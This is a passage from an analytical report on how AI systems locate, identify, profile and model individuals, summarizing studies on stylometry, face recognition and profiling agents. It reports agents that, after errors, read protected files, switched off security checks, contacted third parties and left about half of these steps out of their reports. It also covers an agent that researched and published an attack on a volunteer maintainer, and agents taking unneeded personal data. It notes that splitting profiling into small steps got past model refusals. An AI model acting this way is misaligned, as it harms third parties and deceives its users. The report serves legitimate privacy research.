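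The one-in-10,000 result is fragile, though. For 90% precision at that base rate, the system must name no more than about one unfindable person in a million, a rate too low to measure with a test on 5,000 such people. The calculation can only have given 90% because the system named none of the 5,000 at that threshold, and zero errors in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%. At that rate, precision would be below 2% if one target in 10,000 had a match, but still about 94% if one in ten did. The paper's conclusion is therefore much safer for the 10% case.

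### What the model already knows

An agent can also remember people from its training data. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to separate what an agent remembers from what it finds by searching. They had a model write 822 synthetic interviews about AI at work, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name, and then removed direct identifiers. Because they knew whom each interview portrayed, they could score the answers without judging matches by hand.

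The five best of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. When Wen and Li turned off web search, three open-weight models still named the right person in 15% to 28%. Even with search on, some agents began from memory. In about half of its correct identifications, Moonshot's Kimi K3 either searched for the target's name before any page had shown it or gave the name without ever searching for it. If Petra removed her pages from the web, an agent could no longer read them, but this would not erase what a model had already learned about her in training.

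These rates come from people who had public web pages and had already identified themselves on Reddit. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of the real interviews that Anthropic had published, with scientists and other workers, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That figure is probably too low, because nobody has the true names and some correct guesses may be impossible to verify. Still, it suggests that only a small minority of people in an ordinary collection of interviews can be identified, as in the base-rate example.

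The models' stated confidence helped separate right names from wrong ones. For six configurations with web search, precision was 18% to 45% across all the names they proposed, but 89% to 97% among those they marked as high-confidence. Wrong answers can still harm someone. When the right name was in the search results but a model gave a different answer, it named another specific person in about 82% of cases.

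Wen and Li also tried to protect the interviewees by editing the text. They took 143 interviews in which at least one configuration had identified the interviewee and used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organizations. At least one configuration still identified the person in 85% of them, because a role, a project and a span of years can identify someone without any names. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 34%. Some models detected the resulting contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors and kept their original answer.

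### Recognizing a writer

Writing style can identify a text's author even when the text contains few useful facts. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, traditionally counts features such as common words and sentence structures, and compares an unsigned text with samples from a list of suspects. Language models can help with this comparison. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that measures features such as vocabulary, syntax and readability, which a language model then uses to judge whether two texts have the same author. Petra's former partner could take the samples from a folder of old emails.

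A model may need no samples if its training data included enough of someone's writing. In April 2026 Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had reported on o3 and the beach photo a year earlier, tested this on her unpublished drafts. As she recounts in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words about a foreign political comedy. ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed a different well-known writer. Opus 4.7 also named her from a report on a pupil's schoolwork, a film review and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. Both Claude and ChatGPT named her from a college application essay she had written 15 years before.

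Piper then tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and Claude identified none of them. However, when she gave it messages a friend had written in a chat channel, it guessed Piper and another member, both close friends of the writer. For other passages, it guessed other mutual friends. Piper attributes this to people picking up habits of style from their friends. Such a guess could point an investigator to the writer's social circle, but it also attributes the writer's words to the wrong person.

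One reader of the article suspected that the model had learned that Piper plays this guessing game with AI systems, and so named her whenever a text sounded a little like her. The wrong guess about the friend's messages fits that suspicion. The model might also have had information about the user, but Piper had turned memory off, repeated the test through the API, the interface that programmers use, and asked a friend to run it on his own computer. A reader who tried to replicate her result at first got other names, most of them from a list of writers in the reader's settings. After deleting the list, the reader got Piper's name every time.

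The drafts also contained clues other than style. Piper concedes that the model might have recognized the application essay because it was about competitive debating, which she has written about elsewhere. Her tests also don't measure how often Opus 4.7 names her as the author of strangers' texts, so they can't establish how reliable the answer "Kelsey Piper" is. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists similar reports from 2026 about other people, but people whom a model failed to recognize would have had less reason to write about it.

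### Recognition tested on thousands of texts

In December 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues published much better evidence in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. They gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of possible authors. The largest collection was 15,136 reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

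Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of these texts. Claude Opus 5.5, about two months older, did so for 49%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. The reviews came from 3,342 people, and few of them can have been known for asking chatbots to guess who wrote a text, so that objection to Piper's tests cannot explain the general ability. But the worry about user information was justified. In an early run, Anthropic's coding tool quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text the account holder had written, so the researchers used the API for almost all their tests.

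They also collected 1,258 recent Reddit comments and asked for the username behind each one. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31%. To find the person behind a username, an attacker would still have to match facts in the account's other posts. But the result suggests a risk for people who use a throwaway account, opened for a single post, to keep that post separate from their usual account.

Accuracy depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same Reddit community over the previous year, and 2% of comments by people with no earlier activity there. The researchers also asked models to rate their familiarity with each name or username from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the conference reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. These results support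 Piper's claim that people with little public writing are mostly safe from this kind of recognition.

Piper also predicted that models would need less and less public text, and some evidence supports this too. For Reddit accounts that were only slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, although that group was small. For accounts that were barely familiar or unfamiliar to it, accuracy rose from zero to 8%.

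She forecast that within a year or two a company could paste an anonymous review by a former employee into an AI system and learn who wrote it. The company would have a short list of suspects, which makes identification easier. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 a public list of 3,672 ICML reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. But most employees are not published researchers, and if the model has never seen their writing, the company would have to supply samples of it.

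Fable 5.2 was more often right when it was more confident, as were the best models in Wen and Li's tests. On recent public texts, it gave at least 25% confidence for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. An attacker who used only those answers would still get about four in five of the model's correct names.

### How much of this is style?

A model that identifies a writer may be relying on subject matter as much as style. Among 1,559 recent public peer reviews, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer 80% of the time when the review cited the reviewer's own work, though only 106 reviews did, and 17% of the time when it did not.

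To test whether the topic alone could identify an author, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 new papers and asked for two researchers who work on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers. Given the title and abstract, it did so for 53%. Given the full text and asked who wrote the paper, it did so for 76%. The full text adds facts as well as style, so the increase does not measure style alone.

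In another experiment, which comes closer to isolating the effect of style, the researchers had a model rewrite texts to disguise their style while keeping their content. For the two models tested, accuracy on 398 private peer reviews donated by six researchers fell from about 41% to 15%. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and only from 35% to 31% on new papers. This suggests that style matters a lot in identifying who wrote a peer review and little in papers, where the content reveals who wrote them. Rewriting also protected famous writers less. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, and still attributed between 27 and 28 on average after rewriting.

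The reasons models give for identifying someone are a poor guide to how they did it. Piper called Claude's explanations nonsense and suspected that it invented them afterwards. Desai and colleagues had a model check 5,414 factual claims in the explanations for ICML reviews against web sources, and it found support for 96% of them. But an explanation can be factually accurate without describing what led the model to the name. Someone who wants to avoid recognition therefore can't rely on asking a model which phrases to change.

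Authorship is also easier to identify in longer texts. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed about 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Piper's 125 words were an unusually short sample from an unusually well-known writer.

### Recognizing a face

A face-recognition model converts a picture of a face into an embedding, much as a text model does with a description, and the system compares it with the embeddings of faces stored in a gallery. If the similarity passes a threshold, the system reports a match. It can only name people whose faces are in the gallery. Glasses that store the faces of the wearer's friends cannot name a stranger, but a search service that has indexed photos from the open web may lead to the name of anyone with a captioned picture online.

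Searching a large gallery of faces creates a base-rate problem. If a different person's face passes the match threshold with probability f, a search among N faces returns about N × f wrong matches on average. In a made-up example, if f were one in a million, a search among 100 million faces would return about 100 wrong matches. A stricter threshold would remove many of them but would also miss more old or badly lit pictures of the right person.

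In 2024 two Harvard students showed how to identify strangers with existing products. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026), they looked at people on a train through smart glasses, and the strangers' names, home addresses and relatives appeared on a phone. CaraComp sells face-recognition software, so it has an interest in making the technology look powerful. The students' system combined the glasses' camera with face-matching software and data-broker records, so it profiled people as soon as it identified them. The demonstration shows that this combination can work, but measuring its recall would require counting the passengers it failed to name.

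The demonstration removed a practical obstacle for the attacker. Petra can leave the school's boiler out of her posts or have an AI system rewrite them, but she can't easily hide her face on a train. The other passengers could always see it. Under contextual integrity, the change is that one of them also learns her name and address, which she never gave to anyone there.

In June 2026, WIRED reported that the app for Meta's camera-equipped smart glasses contained code for an unreleased face-recognition feature called NameTag. According to Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, Meta said it was only exploring the technology, but core parts had been in the app since as early as January.

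The pseudonymous researcher Buchodi examined the same app and describes starting its face-recognition code by hand with a test photo (*Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, 2026). The code detected the face, converted it into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, searched a gallery on the phone and, when it found a match, displayed the message "Person Recognized". Buchodi found no sign that the feature was active for ordinary users and did not see Meta send any identities to the phone. It is therefore unclear whether the finished product would have recognized only people the wearer already knew or strangers as well.

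Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). So as of June 2026, Meta's glasses did not let wearers identify the people they saw. The students' method had not depended on such a feature, and in September 2026 CaraComp still said that a camera, face-matching software and broker records could together be used to find a stranger's home address from their face within seconds.

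## Profiling: agents that assemble a record of a named person

An attacker who already knows Petra's name can skip identifying her from a photo or pseudonym and start gathering information about her. The school's staff page, the running club's results and her sister's public photos each reveal a little, but nobody has combined them. AI agents can do this on request, and they sometimes start without being asked.

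### Three tiers of exposure

The lowest of Chen and colleagues' three tiers is direct identifiable information, which an ordinary search returns in plain words. The staff page, for example, lists Petra's full name and work email address.

Contextually inferred information is implied by a single source but not stated in it. Suppose the school newsletter quotes Petra saying she left school in the summer of the London Olympics. The article doesn't give her age, but a language model can work out that she was probably about 18 in 2012.

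Aggregated mosaic information is information that someone can get only by combining several sources. For example, a running club's page names Petra as a regular at its Tuesday evening session and gives the start time. Her sister has posted a public photo from the day Petra's flatmate moved out. Together, these suggest that Petra's flat is empty every Tuesday evening, which appears on neither page.

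The tiers rank information by the effort needed to obtain it, not by its sensitivity. If someone had posted Petra's home address, it would count as direct information, but it might still be the most dangerous item in the record. The tiers also overlap with the other person-targeted operations. Chen and colleagues' example of mosaic information is an agent that names an anonymous poster by combining two posts with a conference's list of accepted papers. The tiers indicate which tool an attacker needs: a search engine for direct information, a language model for inferences from one source, and an agent for mosaic information.

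### How a profiling agent works

Chen and colleagues' profiling agent, IcebergExplorer, works in up to five rounds. In each round, a language model proposes searches, scores the resulting snippets for relevance and novelty, and opens only the promising pages. It then checks that each page is about the right person, since many people share a name, and adds, updates or deletes facts in the record. At the end of the round, it looks for conclusions that can be drawn only by combining several sources, and for gaps that the next round might fill.

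An agent can start with just a name and an employer, because each fact it confirms makes the next search more specific. People also make profiling easier by linking their professional pages to their personal ones or using the same username in several places. Archived copies of a page can remain available after the original is gone.

### The audit of 30 researchers

Chen and colleagues tested the agent on 30 randomly chosen first authors from a computer science conference, all of whom had agreed to take part. Human annotators checked every fact. Three doctoral students in computer science did the same profiling task by hand, and the last row of the table gives their average.

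| Who compiled the record | Refused | Time per target | Facts per target | Facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 21 minutes | 96 | 93% |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 30% | 5 minutes | 70 | 92% |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 3% | 14 minutes | 101 | 79% |
| Agent with Qwen3 | 17% | 2 minutes | 19 | 78% |
| Doctoral students | n/a | 18 minutes | 15 | 100% |

The paper's headline claim is over 90% factual accuracy, within 10 minutes, for under $3 per person. No single model achieved all three in this test. The cost figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes. GPT-4o was fast and accurate, but it refused to profile nine of the 30 people.

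With the three strongest models, the agent found between four and seven times as many facts as the students. That probably exaggerates the difference, because someone who writes up a record by hand may not list every award and publication separately. The students were also not professional investigators. However, the students made no mistakes, while a record of 96 facts at 93% accuracy contains about seven false ones, and GPT-4.1's records contained about 21. The agent's clearer advantage is that it can work unattended. This matters most to someone like a fraudster with a list of 5,000 names, who would not spend 18 minutes on each person, as a stalker might on one.

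Much of what the agent found was mundane, and the largest categories were the targets' accomplishments and their public profiles and posts. Only one of the four models found any facts about health, and only two found any about finances. But the agent also produced claims about where people lived or had lived, which were 87% accurate on average, and about their family, friends and colleagues, which were 94% accurate.

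Accuracy varied widely by topic and model. GPT-4.1 was right about only 21% of the personality traits, values and beliefs it attributed to people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 98%. Gemini did worst on basic facts such as age, sex and ethnicity, with 59% correct. A reader therefore can't use a single accuracy figure for a whole record to judge which parts to trust.

### When the models refused

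Refusal rates depended heavily on how the researchers used the models. Asked for a profile without web access, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder refused for 97% of the targets, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao for 70%, GPT-4o for 10% and DeepSeek V3 for none. Chatbots that could search the web never refused, but Gemini's Deep Research mode, which writes long reports from web sources, refused every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused for only one person in 30 when it worked inside IcebergExplorer, which divides the job into small steps that resemble ordinary reading and summarizing.

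The models refused most often without search, when they had almost nothing to reveal. In those tests, at most 7% of the facts that any model gave were correct. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used the programming interface for the tests without search and the companies' own websites for the others.

Some chatbots profiled people poorly even with search. GPT-4o with search and reasoning made about nine claims per person, 92% of them correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same mode made 17, about 4% of them correct, and Meta AI's research mode made 18, fewer than 1% of them correct. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

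An attacker may not even need a separate chatbot. Chen and colleagues gave usernames to the AI assistants on 11 platforms and asked for profiles of the users. Eight assistants answered directly, and only those on Reddit and WeChat declined. (Some chatbots also give out home addresses on request, which bears on what models should refuse.)

### Why academics are a worst case

Chen and colleagues chose academics as a worst case. Researchers publish under their real names, and universities, journals and conferences keep structured pages about them for years. An agent therefore has plenty to find, and annotators have reliable sources to check its findings against. Petra has one staff page and a few race results, so an agent would probably find much less about her.

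In a second test, thirty volunteers of various ages and occupations, not all of them computer scientists, let the agent profile them and then checked the results themselves. The agent, now running on GPT-4.1, did not refuse to profile anyone. It took six minutes per person and found about 68 facts on each, 92% of them correct, so this test produced both the headline accuracy and the headline speed.

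GPT-4.1's accuracy had been 79% on the academics. The change of judges may explain part of the rise, because people can confirm facts about themselves that an outside annotator would have to mark as unverified. Volunteers for a privacy audit are not a random sample, and neither test included anyone known to be hiding. The tests also can't measure recall, since nobody knows how many facts about a person the web contains.

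One volunteer's results are an example of the mosaic tier. The person had posted about cafés and restaurants, with dates and locations, and no single post was sensitive. The agent used the pattern to infer a weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home and a likely income bracket, all of which the volunteer confirmed. Three-quarters of the volunteers found that someone had published information about them without their consent, and all of them felt they had no control over the sources.

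The researchers also tested whether the profiles would help someone influence the volunteers. They had GPT-4.1 write job suggestions, product suggestions and post titles for each person. In blind comparisons, the versions based on the agent's profile won 87% to 90% of the votes against versions written with no knowledge of the person, and 70% to 80% against versions based on what GPT-4.1 itself could find with search and reasoning. An employer or shop could use such a profile to make better offers, and a fraudster could use it to write a more convincing email.

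### How intrusive people find each tier

Chen and colleagues also ran a user study with 60 other people. They described six situations, including dating, online gaming, a neighbourhood chat prone to disputes and a background check on a client. The participants rated how severely each tier of information would invade someone's privacy. In every situation, they rated direct information lowest, inferences from one source higher, and the mosaic highest.

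The participants also rated kinds of information from 1 to 7, with higher scores for those they minded more. Health and finances scored 7.0, location 6.9, contact details 6.8 and accomplishments 3.1. Contact details are usually direct information, so people care about the type of fact as well as the work that went into finding it. In the audit, the agent found almost nothing about health or finances, and it found most in the categories that people mind least.

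Participants disagreed about whether a stranger who systematically profiles someone from public data invades that person's privacy. Their answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "very severe invasion". Chen and colleagues argue that this supports contextual integrity because the labels "public" and "private" do not capture what people object to. Another possible explanation is that many participants accept searching for public facts in principle and object only when they see the result. The study can't settle this. The researchers recruited through academic networks and institutional mailing lists, about 69% of the participants were men, and most knew language models well.

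A larger but less controlled source points the same way. A Chinese student complained online that anyone could find students through their university's promotional articles, which give names, courses and photos. The student had objected to appearing in them, and a teacher had overruled the objection. The post drew more than 13,000 likes and 2,159 comments, and helplessness was the most prominent feeling in the comments. Being careful about one's own posts is little protection when an employer or a university publishes the facts. (Chen and colleagues propose countermeasures for publishers as well as AI companies, which belong with the question of who should protect the target, as does the role of data brokers.)

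### A blocked file and an unplanned dossier

In all these tests, someone wanted the record, whereas *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when an ordinary task fails and nobody has given them malicious instructions. The agents were given simple jobs, such as summarizing a file or analysing data on a website, and met simulated everyday errors: a missing file, a page that doesn't exist, a server that refuses further requests. The web tasks used copies of ten researchers' homepages, and the email tool only simulated sending.

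In a run that the paper labels "autonomous doxxing", an agent system called Magentic-One, running on GPT-5, had to analyse a data file on one of these sites. The server kept returning a "too many requests" error, so the agent looked for other copies of the file and then explored the rest of the site. It found an email address and links to professional profiles in the owner's résumé. It wrote to the owner asking for the data, then searched the owner's public code for the file until it ran out of time.

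"Doxxing" is a strong word for this. The owner had published the résumé, and the agent did not post the details anywhere. The record it compiled was also thinner than IcebergExplorer's. But the user had asked about a file, and the agent ended up investigating a person because they might have it.

In the paper, 1,297 of 2,000 runs with errors (65%) included at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. Most of the 13 behaviours counted, such as reading a protected file or switching off a security check, don't involve searching for a person, so this is not the rate of profiling. Two of the behaviours are more relevant. Across 912 GPT-5 runs with errors, Jha and colleagues counted 20 cases (about 2%) in which an agent showed the user personal data that it had scraped from outside sources and that the task did not call for. They also counted 192 cases (about 21%) of unrequested outreach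 to third parties, a category that includes collecting someone's contact details and drafting a message as well as sending one.

The errors triggered the behaviour. The 406 runs that succeeded without a simulated error included one unsafe behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. The software around the model also made a large difference. All 912 runs used GPT-5, but one of the four agent systems, HAL, produced 15 of the 20 disclosures of scraped data and 111 of the 192 cases of outreach. A rate for GPT-5 therefore means little without the name of the agent system that gave the model its tools.

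More capable OpenAI models explored websites more when a task failed, and Jha and colleagues suggest this is partly because they are more creative in getting around obstacles. They did not find the same steady rise for outreach or for disclosure of scraped data. A smaller trial with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found unsafe behaviour in 53 of 80 runs, and more of it when the user had turned on a mode telling the agent to persist until it reached its goal.

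Across all models, the agents left about half of the unsafe behaviours out of their final reports, so the user who wanted the data file might never have learned that an agent had looked into the file's owner. Such detours can also harm the user. In an early trial, an agent that could not find a text file on a researcher's site then read every text file in the researcher's public code. One of them was a safety test containing questions about biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account running the agent, and the university's administration and campus security became involved.

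### Taking more of a record than the task needs

An agent that works inside an organization can learn too much about someone without searching the web. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how much personal data agents take from records they are allowed to open. The test has 1,182 cases with synthetic records from 16 areas such as healthcare, finance and schools. In each case, the agent can complete the task with a small, defined set of data. For example, it might need two laboratory values and can request either those two fields or the patient's whole record, which includes a national identity number and a home address.

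All ten agents took data they did not need, at rates from 6.77% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. The test counts a case as soon as the unneeded data reaches the agent, even if the agent never repeats it. Earlier privacy tests mostly measured what agents disclose, so they would have missed many of these cases.

The agents that completed more tasks tended to take more data. The rank correlation between the completion rate and the rate of taking data was 0.82, where 1 would mean that both rates put the agents in the same order. When Zhang and colleagues counted only completed tasks, the rate of taking data had almost the same range, from 7.6% to 53.9%, which suggests that weak agents did not take less only because they failed before reaching the data.

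Ten agents are too few to establish a general rule, and capability is clearly not the only cause. Four agents each completed about 80% of the tasks, but they took unneeded data in 18%, 21%, 29% and 48% of cases. GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and took unneeded data less than half as often. So developers can apparently train capable agents that collect less, though the study doesn't identify what OpenAI did differently.

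Instructions helped only partly. A system prompt that told agents which kinds of excess to avoid lowered GPT-5.1's rate from 20.6% to 11.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.2% to 36.5%. For all five agents given the prompt, the rate stayed above half its original level. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting what the tools return, so that an agent that needs two laboratory values never receives an address.

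After the task, each agent also received a follow-up question, with its tools switched off, to test whether it would disclose something sensitive. The agents did so in 17% to 58% of cases. They disclosed most often when the sensitive fact had to be inferred, such as a pregnancy from a list of purchases. Nissenbaum's department store example involves the same inference, although here no store was trying to find out.

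### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library for the Python programming language. As far as anyone has established, no user had told the agent to investigate him. An account had submitted an AI-generated contribution that proposed a minor speed improvement (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors (PC Gamer, *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*).

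The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, answered with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words on Shambaugh. The post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, accused him by name of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents were not welcome. According to Shambaugh's account in PC Gamer, the agent had researched his personal information and used it against him. The agent later published an apology.

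Shambaugh then investigated the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, he reports that the agent's account on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, was active for 59 hours without a break, and that the attack appeared eight hours into that period. He was unusually well defended because he recognized the author as an AI agent, had already removed his details from data brokers' databases and could write a public reply the same day.

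About a week after the attack, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for agents that work continuously with little supervision, and the operator switched it between models from several companies.

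In a statement that The Shamblog reproduces, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, keep a blog and deal with comments itself, and usually sent it only a few words at a time. After the agent reported angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional", but left it running for six more days and has not explained why.

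The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, to support free speech, and not to be an "asshole". It contained no instructions to research or attack anyone, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was. It also had none of the elaborate prompts that people usually need to trick a model into misbehaving.

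### How much a human was involved

A human set the agent up, gave it public accounts and a blog, told it to handle responses on its own, and kept it running after the attack. No outsider has established whether that person requested or approved the attack.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or review, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. He cites several signs of the first possibility, including the continuous activity, the speed and breadth of the research, the factual errors typical of AI, and the contrast between the blog's polished style and the operator's misspelled writing. His reasons for doubting it are that the operator is anonymous, that the statement and the personality file could be invented, and that no logs exist beyond the public GitHub record.

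The continuous activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, because a person would have slept. It is weaker evidence about whether the operator gave instructions, since the operator could have typed one sentence at any time in those first eight hours. The personality file in the operator's statement matches the one the agent had published, but the operator could post to the agent's blog, so the match is not independent confirmation. The agent's own comments don't help much, because in one it attributed its guidance to an operator but also claimed to have deployed itself.

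There are also general reasons for caution. 404 Media points out that people had passed off a lot of human activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as the work of agents. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the agent's authorship only as alleged. Shambaugh's 75% is a careful estimate based on close study of the evidence, but he was also the victim, and nobody can check his judgement.

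Even if the agent acted alone, it isn't clear where its combativeness came from. The operator may have written the combative lines in its file, or the agent may have added them, since OpenClaw's standard file invites agents to edit their own personality. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. Shambaugh thinks it was most likely a mixture of the operator's writing and the agent's edits.

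### What "aimed at" means when no user chose the target

Since a target is whoever a search is about, the owner of the missing data file and Shambaugh can both count as targets even if no user chose them. Without a user's request, we have to judge a search by the agent's behaviour. A search is aimed at a person if the agent chooses its steps by whether they will yield information about that person. IcebergExplorer clearly meets this test because it scores each result for relevance to the target. In the run with the blocked data file, the agent's first steps were aimed at the file, and its search shifted to the owner at about the point where it opened the résumé. Readers can find that point in the log without making assumptions about the agent's mind. The research on Shambaugh also meets the test, whoever ordered the attack, because it was used in a post about him.

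Most of the PrivacyPeek cases are less clear examples of profiling. The user may have already chosen the patient, leaving the agent to decide only how much of the record to take. An agent that requests every field for one patient would probably do the same for another. This is better described as careless collection than as profiling, although it leaves a fuller record in the agent's memory that someone else could exploit.

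Whether a search has a target and who is responsible for it are separate questions. The operator says they did not choose Shambaugh. But they sent an agent to offer code to strangers and told it to answer them by itself, while it was running under written instructions not to back down. Some maintainer was bound to reject its code eventually. An operator can therefore make an agent likely to target a certain kind of person, here a volunteer who rejects its code, without learning that person's name.

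Shambaugh argues that whether someone ordered the attack matters less than many people think. If someone did, harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace, and if no one did, software has attacked a person who stood in its way. That is fair from the target's point of view, but the difference matters more for preventing the next attack, because a model can refuse a user who asks for a dossier, and there is no such request to refuse when an agent picks its own target. The warning signs are then in the agent's own steps, and in Jha and colleagues' runs, the agents left about half of their unsafe steps out of their reports.

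## Modelling: predicting and imitating a specific person

An attacker who has compiled a record of Petra may still not know whether she is short of money, or how she would answer an email that seemed to come from the headteacher. The first requires inferring an unstated trait, and the second requires simulating her.

A system can be good at predicting a person and bad at imitating them, or the reverse. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), one of Meta's Llama models correctly inferred the broad occupational group of 36% of social media users, compared with 78% for Google's Gemini. But the two models did equally well at imitating the posts of consenting users, who called each model's imitations "definitely me" or "probably me" in 44 of 60 cases. How impressive that score is depends on how often people would accept an imitation of somebody else's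 posts as their own.

The evidence on modelling is weaker than the evidence on locating and identifying. A photo has one true location and an account usually has one owner, so researchers can mark an answer right or wrong. Predictions about a person are often harder to check, because income changes, people misjudge their own personalities, and nobody knows how Petra would have answered an email she never received. There is also less research on modelling. *Position* (2025), a review of work on privacy and language models, found that only 5.8% of that work dealt with inferring attributes indirectly, and much of this small share concerned older methods.

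### Guessing what someone never wrote

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) published the first comprehensive study of trait inference by language models, *Beyond Memorization*. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location. In the paper's example, a comment mentions a junction where the writer always gets stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre.

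GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' own answer for 85.5% of attributes, ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. The researchers did not know the users' true attributes, so they read the profiles, searched the web where necessary, and kept only the answers they were at least "quite certain" about. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with a careful human reader and excludes every attribute that reader could not work out. About a quarter of the original answers were in the easiest category, which includes facts that users had stated directly.

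When software masked obvious clues such as direct mentions of places, GPT-4 could still often infer location from slang and other context, though its accuracy fell from 86% to 55%. Staab and colleagues also tested a chatbot that steered friendly conversations towards clues about the user. In tests where other chatbots played the users, it guessed 59% of ages, sexes and locations correctly.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) had better answers to check guesses against, because participants reported their own age, gender and country. The 1,057 participants, in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, also donated their complete ChatGPT histories. The researchers removed messages in which people described themselves and had an open-weight Llama model guess the three traits from the rest. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision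 and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Trait | Always guessing the most common answer | Conventional classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model was far better than the alternatives at identifying participants' countries, but it barely beat the conventional classifier on age. For 212 of the Indian participants, who also donated their search and YouTube histories, income and voting preference were the hardest traits to infer from any of their records. An attacker's inference about whether Petra is short of money is therefore one of the less reliable ones.

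Results are better when people discuss the subject at length. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferred facts, and one of its three guesses was right for 94.3%. The second figure overstates the model's accuracy, because three different random guesses at a question with four possible answers would include the right one 75% of the time. The first guess was right only 39.6% of the time when the model inferred how often someone gets social or emotional support.

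People often agree with what a model infers about them. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), 14 people rated inferences drawn from their own social media, and only 13 of 252 ratings were below 4 out of 5. The sample is very small, and because people tend to accept general or flattering descriptions of themselves, their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a separate record.

Personality is harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) took 555 interviews with American adults about recent emotional and social experiences and compared three models' personality scores with a questionnaire from the same session. The highest correlation on any question was 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation between people. All three models' scores for how outgoing someone was correlated negatively with people's own answers.

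The questionnaire had only ten questions, so it was itself a rough measure, and newer models may do better. A more lasting problem is consistency. When the researchers ran one model three times, it gave nearly the same trait scores each time. An employer who repeated the test on Petra to check it would probably get the same result, whether or not it was right.

### Simulating a thousand people

The best-known simulations of individuals are in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. A language model was then given one participant's interview and answered questions as that person.

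The 2024 version of the paper reported a relative accuracy of 85%, which means that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives more to compare with. These are its results on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

| Source of the answers | Share correct |
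|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

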